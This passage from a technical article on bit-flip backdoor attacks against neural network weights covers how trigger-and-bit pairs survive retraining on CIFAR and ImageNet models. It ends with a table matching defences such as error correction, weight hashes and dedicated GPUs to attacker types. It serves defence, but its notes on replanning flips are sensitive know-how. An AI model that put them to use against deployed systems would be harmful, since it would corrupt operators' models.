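| ImageNet | 0.65% | 2.15% | 98.9% |

The mean success rate fell to roughly what the trigger had achieved without a flip, so most planned flips had become nearly useless. But some pairs of bit and trigger still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Because the mean on CIFAR-100 was 1.4%, at most about 1.4% of pairs there could have done so. By the same reasoning, the limit on CIFAR-10 is about 13%.

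Pairs can survive retraining because it hardly affects the triggers. On CIFAR-10, five passes of retraining changed the average output of the targeted features by only 0.003. An attacker who can read the new weights can plan the attack again. Otherwise, the attacker doesn't know which pairs still work and needs another flip for each wrong guess.

Li and colleagues retrained clean networks and then attacked them, so they tested retraining as prevention. They didn't test whether it removes an existing flip. Reloading the weights is a faster and more certain repair. Retraining makes more sense for an open-weight model, because it gives the operator weights that nobody else has, but it requires training data and may reduce accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 86.5% in the retraining test, compared with 87.45% originally.

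### Which defences suit which attacker

No single measure stops every attacker, and some combinations are redundant. For example, a model on a dedicated machine doesn't need encryption to protect it from other tenants. A malicious cloud provider can defeat both measures.

| Attacker | Useful combination | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer who doesn't know the weights | Private weights, error correction and regular hash checks | Random damage between checks |
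| Another customer who knows the weights | A dedicated machine, or else PRAC or authenticated memory with hash checks | PRAC and authentication depend on the hardware |
| A malicious program on the operator's own machine | Error correction, PRAC or page exclusion, and hash checks | An incomplete map of weak cells |
| Someone who can write to all of a graphics card's memory | A dedicated card, limits on its access to the host, and a reset before reloading | The attacker can falsify checks that run on the card |
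| A dishonest cloud provider or technician | Hardware that the operator owns and guards | Cost, and the operator's own staff |

For an open-weight model on a rented workstation card, the most practical combination of defenses is probably exclusive use of the card, error correction and an hourly hash of the weights on the card. If the hash changes, the operator should reload the model on another machine, because the attacker could still exploit the same weak memory cells on the old one.
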